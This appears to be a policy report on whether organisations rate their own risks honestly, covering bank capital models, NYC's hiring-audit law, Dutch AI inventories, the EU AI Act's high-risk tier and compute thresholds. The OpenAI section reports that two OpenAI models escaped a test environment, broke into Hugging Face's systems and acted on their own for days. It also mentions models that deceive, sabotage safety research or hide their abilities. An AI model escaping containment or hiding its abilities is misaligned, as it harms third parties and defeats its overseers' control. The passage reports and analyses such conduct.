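xAI's treatment of an earlier model is more telling. A week after publishing the limit, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. That was a choice about the rule's scope, and the company made it when it already had a model that exceeded the limit.

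### Banks' own risk models

International banking rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate generally means the bank needs less capital for the loan. The arrangement is attractive because a bank knows more about its borrowers than a supervisor does. It resembles self-classification under the AI Act, where the provider knows most about the system and bears the cost of a high rating.

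Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used data on individual loans to study Germany's introduction of model-based regulation. Banks adopted it in stages, so the study could compare loans under the new and old approaches. It found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and that banks with more to gain under-reported it by more.

An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* puts the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. At that rate, a bank that expected 100 defaults from 10,000 loans would get between 150 and 200. Loans made under the new approach also had higher default and loss rates than loans under the old one, even though the capital rules treated them as safer.

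Two of the findings make honest mistakes a less convincing explanation for the optimistic models. A bank could honestly underestimate risk by relying on data from a few good years, for example, but its errors shouldn't then grow with the money it saves by making them, as these did. Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests that the staff who set prices had a more accurate view of the risk than the one the bank gave its supervisor.

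This is the strongest evidence of strategic rating in any of these studies, but it doesn't show fraud. Modelling involves many defensible choices, such as which years of data to use, and a bank can make each one in its own favour without entering a false number. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that large banks often exploited this discretion to reduce their capital. They see advantages in simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets. Simpler measures give banks less discretion but ignore real differences in risk, so a regulator who adopts them accepts more rule errors in exchange for less manipulation.

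### Falls in nursing homes

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars based on inspections, staffing and measures of care quality. The homes themselves supply the records behind several of the quality measures, including how many residents have a fall that causes a major injury. A home that leaves out some of these falls looks safer to families comparing homes.

*Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) checked these reports against hospital bills. When a resident goes to hospital with a broken hip, the hospital bills Medicare, the public insurer for older people, whether or not the home reports the fall. The researchers identified about 151,000 major falls in the billing data, and homes had reported only 57.5% of them.

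The homes left out more than two in five serious falls, which made their quality scores look better. The comparison doesn't reveal why, because a missing fall looks the same on the form whatever the reason. Some homes may have hidden falls to protect their rating, while others may have kept poor records or misunderstood which falls to report. The German researchers knew which banks had the most to gain, so they could argue that the banks acted strategically.

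### New York's hiring law

Companies have had few opportunities to manipulate an AI tier, because most of the duties are new or haven't started. New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception. Since July 2023 it has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. It has only two tiers, covered and not covered, and employers themselves decide which one they are in.

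The city's definition gives employers plenty of room to avoid coverage. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a decision, an interview 35% and references 25%, the software is covered. If the employer changes the weights to 38%, 38% and 24%, a difference applicants would hardly notice, the score no longer counts for more than the interview, and the same software can fall outside the law.

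For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023. The researchers counted 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, they counted 14 with audits and 12 with notices.

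The researchers refuse to call those numbers mass evasion, although they look like it. They use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have put the audit where nobody can find it. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

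The missing figure is the number of employers with a covered tool. If 20 of the 391 had one, 18 audits would mean that nearly all of them had complied, but if 200 did, fewer than one in ten had. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched more widely and found 116 public audits by early November 2024, but that higher count doesn't show how many employers had a covered tool.

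The contents of the audits are a little more suggestive. An audit reports impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. *Null Compliance* found that only 9 of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results.

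Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could help an applicant who sues for discrimination. The researchers put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer breaks the law if it accepts that its tool is covered and then hides the audit, but not if it reasonably concludes that the tool isn't covered. The auditors' accounts are second-hand, however, and don't show how common this is.

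The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found very little wrong, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies. These involved matters such as the bias auditor's independence and the data behind the bias audit. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

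All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the 17 potential violations are evidence that the city missed poor compliance among companies that had come forward. They don't help establish how many other companies wrongly decided they were exempt.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those others, but most of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is also unlikely to complain about it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

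### The Dutch government's own ratings

Public bodies also rate their own AI. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare which tools they use. The Netherlands has a fuller record because its Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations in 2024 to list their AI systems and estimate each one's tier under the AI Act.

For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), Dutch central government organisations listed 287 AI systems that they were using or testing. They rated 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk, and did not know the tier of the other 42. They said they had assessed the risks of 132 systems (46%), had not assessed 81, and didn't know whether an assessment existed for the other 74. A third of the systems they considered high-risk had no assessment.

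Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, warned in its *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that the government has to judge its own risks and has an incentive to choose the minimal tier. A month later, the court wrote more tentatively in its slides, *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), that there "might be" an incentive to downplay the ratings.

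In January 2025 the responsible state secretary, Szabó, told parliament that he did not share the concern. He answered that a supervisor would oversee high-risk systems and could punish organisations that misclassified them (*Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2025). That is a reason to expect a weaker incentive once supervision starts, but it doesn't show that the incentive was absent in 2024, when organisations made these ratings and no supervisor was checking them.

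The court did not check the ratings either, so the audit can't show whether organisations acted on the incentive. Providers have to meet most of the Act's duties, so organisations had the strongest incentive to give low ratings to systems they had built themselves. Yet they rated 17 of their 115 in-house systems as high-risk (15%), compared with 13 of the other 172 (8%), which is the opposite of what the incentive alone would lead us to expect. In-house systems may simply have had riskier uses, such as choosing whom to investigate, and this could hide some under-rating.

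Confusion is at least as plausible an explanation as manipulation. Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints. One rated its system minimal risk, another limited and the third high. The court notes that they may have used the systems for different purposes, which could justify different tiers. Another organisation had put simple systems, and those with no outside impact, in the minimal tier, and advanced image and text processing in the limited tier. It expected to change some of these ratings when it classified the systems properly.

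### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company's Preparedness Framework sets two tiers for dangerous abilities, High and Critical, and this was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in the High tier. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company couldn't rule out that it belonged there and treated it as High as a precaution.

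OpenAI had therefore chosen the higher tier when in doubt, the opposite of what the German banks did. The dispute was about the duties that came with that tier. The framework calls for safeguards against misuse by hackers and against misalignment, meaning that the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that a High rating for cybersecurity triggered both and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published plans, so the omission could be illegal.

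OpenAI rejected this reading (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said the additional safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found, through its tests and internal experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It was confident that it had complied with the law, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report had clarified the intended meaning.

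The two sides disagreed about both the rule and the facts. On the rule, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he didn't find the framework ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The timing also weakens OpenAI's case, because the company published its clarification along with the first model that would have triggered the disputed duty, and outsiders can't tell whether it had always understood the rule that way. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release.

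The facts about autonomy are less clear. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Its safety report describes GPT-5.3-Codex's results in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", but a model can improve without reaching the level OpenAI had in mind. When the security company Irregular tested the model on planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges in one of the test sets.

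California's Attorney General could have settled the legal question, but the office would not say whether it was investigating. The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, who said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. That is a fair question about the newer models, which reportedly acted on their own for days, but their behavior doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

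On the public evidence, the Midas Project's reading of the framework is more natural than OpenAI's, but nobody has shown that OpenAI adopted its reading in bad faith. Much depended on who interpreted the rule, and OpenAI wrote the framework, tested the model, decided what the results meant and resolved the ambiguity.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's first safety policy, recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" in a passage that Gallagher quotes. The pressure arose because a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety conditions. Unlike a bank, which can't rewrite its capital rules, an AI company can change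 its own tiers when they become inconvenient.

### Telling evasion from error

There are few published audits in New York and few high-risk ratings in The Hague. Organisations may be evading the higher tier or misreading the rules, or they may have few hazardous systems. The counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, but other data would.

| Data to collect | If firms are evading | If firms are making honest mistakes | If there are few hazards |
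|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ratings of randomly chosen low-tier systems | Many errors, mostly in the firm's favour | Errors in both directions | Few errors |
| Ratings by firms with more and less to gain | Lower where the gain is larger | No link with the gain | No link, once systems with similar uses are compared |
| The firm's private view of the risk, such as prices, insurance or internal tests | Worse than the official rating | In line with the official rating | In line with the official rating |
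| Later harm in the low tier | More than the ratings imply | More than the ratings imply | Rare |

No single row is conclusive. Honest mistakes can also favour the firm if a rule's wording misleads everyone in the same direction. Firms with more to gain from a low rating may differ in other ways, and harm can take years to appear. The case against the German banks is fairly strong because three of these tests agree. Banks under-reported risk more when they had more to gain, interest rates suggested that staff knew the risk was higher than reported, and more borrowers defaulted than the models had predicted.

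Researchers could do this only because they had records of individual loans, including the ones that banks called safe. A similar study in New York would begin with the customer lists of companies that sell hiring software, which would show which employers have a tool, whether or not they think the law covers it. Investigators would then need to see how a random sample of those employers use the scores.

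The Dutch inventory could become useful in a similar way, because organisations rated their systems more than three years before the EU's main high-risk duties begin in December 2027. If the court repeated the inventory after that date, it could follow the same systems and ask why any rating had changed. A system that moved down a tier while its use stayed the same would deserve a closer look, although some of the organisations warned in 2024 that their first ratings were rough guesses.

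## Can people sort AI systems into the EU's tiers correctly?

A Dutch official who rates a fingerprint system as minimal risk may want to avoid the AI Act's duties, or may have misread the law. A misreading is more plausible if the law is hard to apply. Article 6, which defines the high-risk tier, works like a checklist, and many systems are easy to classify with it. For others, the classification depends on a phrase in the sales material or a clause in a different law. Researchers have watched people struggle with those parts, but their studies don't establish how often people choose the wrong tier under the final Act.

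### The route through Article 6

The provider has to classify its system before selling it or putting it into use. The steps below follow the draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The question about profiling comes before the exemption because a system that profiles people can't use it.

| Step | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it an AI system, and does the Act allow its use? | If not, Article 6 doesn't matter |
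| 2 | Is it a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and does that law require a third-party check? | If yes to both, high-risk |
| 3 | Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? | If not, and step 2 didn't apply, not high-risk |
| 4 | Does it profile people? | If yes, high-risk |
| 5 | Does it meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3)? | If yes, exempt; if not, high-risk |

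Step 2 is the product route, which uses Annex I, a list of about 20 laws on goods such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. In its draft, the European Commission treats software as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would create danger. Software that makes a gas boiler burn fuel more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could fill a house with carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the family with a cold house or a bigger bill.

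The condition about third-party checks is easy to misread. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows official standards. According to the draft, the product still counts as requiring a check even if the manufacturer skips it. A safety component in a toy can therefore be high-risk even if no third party checks the toy.

Step 3, the listed-use route, depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The European Commission would establish this from everything the provider publishes, including instructions, advertisements and technical documents. A line in the terms of service that forbids use in hiring won't keep a product off the list if the brochure shows a recruiter using it. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes them. Having a person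 make the final decision doesn't take a system off the list either.

A provider can use Article 6(3) to take a listed system out of the high-risk tier. The system has to meet only one of four conditions, but the European Commission interprets all four narrowly. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
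| Improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Replacing the result with a substantially different one |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a case | Recommending how to decide the case |

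A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. A program that looks for bias in anonymised hiring records can qualify under the third condition. If it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the hiring decisions, it is profiling them and stays in the high-risk tier. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them.

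It isn't settled whether a provider using the exit has to assess risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* treats the exit as an assessment of the particular system, with the four conditions as signs of low risk. The Commission's draft rules out any separate risk assessment, so a system can leave the tier if it meets one condition, even if some risk remains, but has to stay if it meets none, even if its provider can show it is harmless. The Commission's reading is easier to check, but it allows rule errors in both directions.

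A provider that uses the exit must write down its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. The EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 kept both duties but shortened the registration form. Researchers studying how providers use the exit can start from the database, but it won't include a system if its provider wrongly thinks the system isn't on the Annex III list.

### One recruitment tool, two descriptions

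Suppose a company sells a program that extracts each applicant's education, skills and work history from their CV, and recruiters use the results to fill a vacancy. The company could describe the program's purpose in two ways.

| Step | "Organises CVs in a searchable database" | "Ranks applicants by how well they fit the job" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI system with a permitted use? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Product route? | No | No |
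| 3. Listed use? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| 4. Profiling? | No, it records facts | Yes, it evaluates people's suitability |
| 5. Exit? | Yes | Closed by step 4 |
| Result | Exempt, but registered | High-risk |

The answers for the two programs first differ at step 4. Even without the rule on profiling, the ranking program would fail step 5, because a ranking evaluates the applicants before any recruiter has done so. This would be true even if the recruiter were free to ignore the ranking. Yet the two programs could share almost all their code, because a program that has extracted every applicant's years of experience needs little more code to rank the applicants.

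These two descriptions differ enough for the draft to give clear answers, but it is less clear about programs that fall between them. One of its exempt examples is a program that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. One of its high-risk examples is a program that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience or technical skills, searches several sources including the agency's own CV database, and produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the exempt database for nurses with five years' experience will also get a list of matching candidates. Perhaps the Commission means that the first program finds exact matches while the second judges who matches, but it doesn't say so, and many real products do some of each.

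The Commission's draft also contains a slip in this example, describing the CV database as a narrow procedural task but citing the clause on preparatory tasks. The program is exempt under either condition, but a provider has to record which one it relies on, so anyone copying the example would have to guess which one the Commission meant.

A system's tier can also depend on who uses it. A program that ranks vacancies is outside the high-risk tier if a jobseeker runs it herself and only she sees the results. If an employment agency uses a similar program to suggest vacancies to jobseekers, it is high-risk, because caseworkers may rely on it and it affects which jobs people hear about. There is a reasonable argument for that difference, but someone who knows only what the software computes couldn't place it in a tier.

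### How practitioners managed

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how people who build and manage AI systems classify them. They turned the Act's rules into a web tool that asks a series of questions, which two legal experts checked. All the participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees.

In the first round, 11 practitioners each classified a real system from their own work while at least two researchers watched remotely. One system analysed camera footage from trains for signs of fighting, and another estimated voltages in local power grids. Several terms caused trouble, including "AI system". "Safety component" was especially difficult because the AI Act and the EU's machinery law define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could apply it to the AI Act and choose the wrong tier without noticing.

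The wording of the tool's questions also misled people. When answering the questions about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. This error tends to put a system in too high a tier, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to avoid duties. In a follow-up survey, half of the respondents said they felt confident using the tool to classify a system on their own.

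In the second round, 67 people used the tool without an observer while it logged their clicks. Afterwards, 21 of them (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about product law, which asks whether another EU law covers the system and requires a third-party check. To answer it, a user has to know which products the law covers and which procedure it prescribes for each. Since explaining the difficulty was optional, more than nine people may have had trouble with that question.

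These figures measure difficulty and confidence, not accuracy, so the 31% isn't an error rate. People may answer a question correctly or incorrectly however hard they find it. Schnitzer and colleagues say they saw several misclassifications but don't count them, and they had no court or regulator decisions to compare the answers with.

The choice of company probably affected which questions seemed hardest. A large industrial company makes many things that EU product laws cover, so its staff often have to work through the product route. At a firm that sells only hiring software, the product question would be easy, and Article 6(3) would probably cause more trouble. The company also recruited the 67 participants through its internal channels, and people who respond to such an invitation may know more about the Act than their colleagues.

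The study is better evidence of what helps people classify systems. Participants opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other kind of support, while links to the text of the Act were the least effective. In the questionnaire, participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful feature, but only six of the 67 looked up an expert's contact details. The researchers recommended an official catalogue of classified systems, with reasons for each result. Participants had none because the researchers collected their data before the Commission published its draft guidelines, so the same people might find the task easier now.

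In 2024, Hanif and colleagues tested accuracy more directly by giving people without legal training a decision tree based on the Act and checking whether they could classify AI systems correctly. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, this was early evidence that people could classify systems themselves. But Hanif and colleagues used a draft of the Act, so their results don't show how accurately people apply the final version of Article 6.

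In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified about 100 business systems under a draft of the Act. It placed 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% below it, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. Legislators rewrote the high-risk rules in Article 6 before they passed the Act, so the 40% is not an estimate of the share of systems that are ambiguous today.

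### Language models on the same task

A company without a lawyer may well ask a language model which tier its AI system belongs to. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this use. One language model wrote 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to belong to a particular tier. A smaller model then looked up relevant articles of the Act and classified the descriptions.

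| Tier | Descriptions | Share the model recognised (sensitivity) | Share of its choices that were right (positive predictive value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited (transparency duties) | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model chose the intended tier for 71% of the descriptions. The rates imply that it missed about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems and put most of those in the limited tier. Only about one of the 30 systems it labeled minimal belonged in a higher tier. Most of its errors therefore put a system in too high a tier, and most of those would place little burden on a provider because the limited tier carries few duties. The model also missed about 10 of the 86 high-risk systems, which would matter more if it put them in a lower tier.

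But the test's answer key is weak. A system counts as high-risk because the researchers asked the first model to write a high-risk example, not because a court, regulator or panel of lawyers judged it to be one. The researchers did some checks but say that legal experts still need to validate the descriptions. They found some descriptions ambiguous, such as that of a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, which could be high-risk or prohibited. They based the limited tier partly on Article 10 of the Act, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. The second model may therefore have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the answer key.

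The descriptions were probably also easier than real cases. The researchers told the first model to write prohibited examples that clearly broke the rules, whereas real providers seldom describe their products in a way that makes a violation obvious. But Davvetas and colleagues deliberately used a simple set-up and present the result as a demonstration, so a stronger model might do much better. A better test would use real product documents, including sales material, and compare the model's answers with those of several independent lawyers.

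### What the Commission's draft settles

The draft guidelines had been due in February 2026, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. They settle, at least for now, some questions that providers might otherwise have answered in their own favour. A provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by adding a human reviewer or by splitting a high-risk system into several harmless-looking parts. The Commission would assess the parts together if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone.

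The draft also gives dozens of worked examples, which is the kind of help Schnitzer's participants used most. The better examples come in pairs. For example, a program that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk, because those choices affect who can get the job. A reader can work out the principle from such a pair and apply it to a product the Commission hasn't thought of.

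The examples reduce disagreement, but the principle still depends on matters of degree. To be high-risk, a recruitment tool has to influence the hiring decision "appreciably", and a preparatory task must not "materially influence" an outcome. Suppose a program highlights the skills in each CV that match the advertisement but gives no score. A busy recruiter may read only the highlighted parts, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the program presents facts or evaluates the applicant.

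The definition of a safety component has also changed since the Commission published the draft. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the old definition was unclear and risked extending the high-risk tier too far, and software has no safety function if it only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience. The new definition and the rest of the product route apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. The boiler example depends on the danger if the software fails, not on what the software is for, so providers will need the Commission to confirm that it still holds.

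The Commission extended the deadline for its consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the Commission's view, so a provider that disagrees would be wise to write down why.

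### Errors in the list itself

A provider could answer every question in Article 6 correctly and still end up with the wrong tier, as with the mushroom app. Such a rule error would come from the legislators' advance judgement of whole classes of use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* calls this judgement an abstract risk assessment, and points out that neither the impact assessment behind the Act nor the Commission's guidelines up to 2025 gave a method for calculating the risk.

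Article 6(3) can correct some of these errors by letting a provider exempt a fairly harmless system from the high-risk tier even though its use is listed. No matching step adds a dangerous system whose use is unlisted. The Commission would have to amend Annex III, which it reviews every year, and it can add a use only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Since nobody published a risk calculation for those uses, the Commission has no figure to compare a new one with. If the legislators overestimated the danger of some listed uses, those uses are also a poor standard for judging additions.

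The main argument for the list, as for coarse tiers in general, is predictability. The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive, so a company whose product is plainly not on it need not worry about the listed-use route. The list also has the same effect in every member state, apart from some national powers in areas such as education.

Scoring each system separately would avoid some rule errors. But the Act's definition of risk can be read in several ways, so two honest providers could place the same product in different tiers. Disputes would also be harder to settle for good. If the Court of Justice ruled that a filtered search of CVs counts as a shortlist, every company selling such a search would know its legal position. Other companies would learn much less from a ruling on one product's risk score.

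That is a good argument for having a list, though a predictable list can still be wrong. It is a weaker argument for Article 6 as a whole, because several of the article's steps are much less predictable than the list. Schnitzer's participants had trouble with definitions and product law, and the draft's recruitment examples are hardest to tell apart when a provider wants to use the exit.

Some of this uncertainty may fade. Schnitzer and colleagues compare the AI Act with the EU's rules on medical devices, which also sort products into risk classes but cause less uncertainty, perhaps because they build on decades of practice. Providers of AI systems will have to make their first classifications without court rulings on Article 6.

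## Do compute thresholds and capability tests pick out the most dangerous models?

Article 6 hardly matters to the provider of a general-purpose model. In Europe and California, the main test is how many computing operations the developer used to train the model, which is much easier to establish than whether a search of CVs counts as a shortlist. But developers have been training more capable models with the same number of operations, and by late 2026 some models that had advanced the frontier of AI fell below California's threshold.

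### Why legislators chose compute

A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. When developers use similar methods, models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so compute can serve as a proxy for danger. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model can do.

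A high compute threshold also exempts developers who can't afford to reach it. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote before the legislature passed SB 53, compared compute with other thresholds and advised combining it with other measures.

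Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The Commission can therefore correct misclassifications both above and below the threshold, provided someone brings the right model to its attention.

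California's SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model below the threshold doesn't count, however capable it is. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill by excluding foundation models below the threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. They also raised the revenue test for the fuller set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. The revenue test was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to an earlier analysis for the Assembly.

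### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, announced on X that the company had trained most of that year's Claude releases with less than 10^26 FLOP. He said these included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities" (quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

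Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, reports that he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, but the developer would use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A threshold for single training runs doesn't count the compute used for experiments.

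McCandlish's statement doesn't name the models or give a total for any of them, and "most" allows for the strongest ones to be above the line. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic counted compute. backslashN reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. It is still unclear how to treat artificial training data, which developers often generate with an existing model. The preamble to the AI Act counts the compute used for this. SB 53 mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not the generation of data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the original run, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 4 × 10^25 to generate data. The total is 8 × 10^25 without the data and 1.2 × 10^26 with it, so the model crosses California's line only if data generation counts.

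Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, guesses that several of Anthropic's Opus models were below 10^26 FLOP and that its stronger Mythos and Fable models were above it. This is an outsider's estimate, but it fits the disclosure's wording. If Nesov is right, California's threshold covered the strongest Claude models and missed some that were slightly less capable. The disclosure therefore shows that the compute threshold misses some very capable models, but not that it misses the most dangerous one.

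A capable model that falls below the compute threshold because it was trained efficiently may be a rule error. So far such errors may have mattered little, because Anthropic tests and reports on its models anyway. The gap is bigger for models that a company uses only internally. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, large developers must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only for frontier models as the law defines them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. If that internal model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the duty doesn't apply to it.

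### How a fixed line ages

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs about a sixth of the compute to reproduce an ability one year later. The table applies this rate to an ability that at first takes slightly more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Time since the first model with the ability | Compute needed to reproduce it | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
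|---|---|---|---|
| None | Just over 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

The ability would also fall below the EU's line in about 15 months, or in just over two years if efficiency improved only threefold a year.

A single yearly multiplier is a simplification. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A developer well below the frontier would then gain less than the average multiplier implies, and abilities would take longer to become achievable with compute below the thresholds than the table shows.

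Developers are also spending more on compute, which pushes more models over the thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross them. When they wrote in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow roughly fourfold a year, that 60% to 70% of it would go to uses other than training released models, and that the rest would be divided among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

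| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

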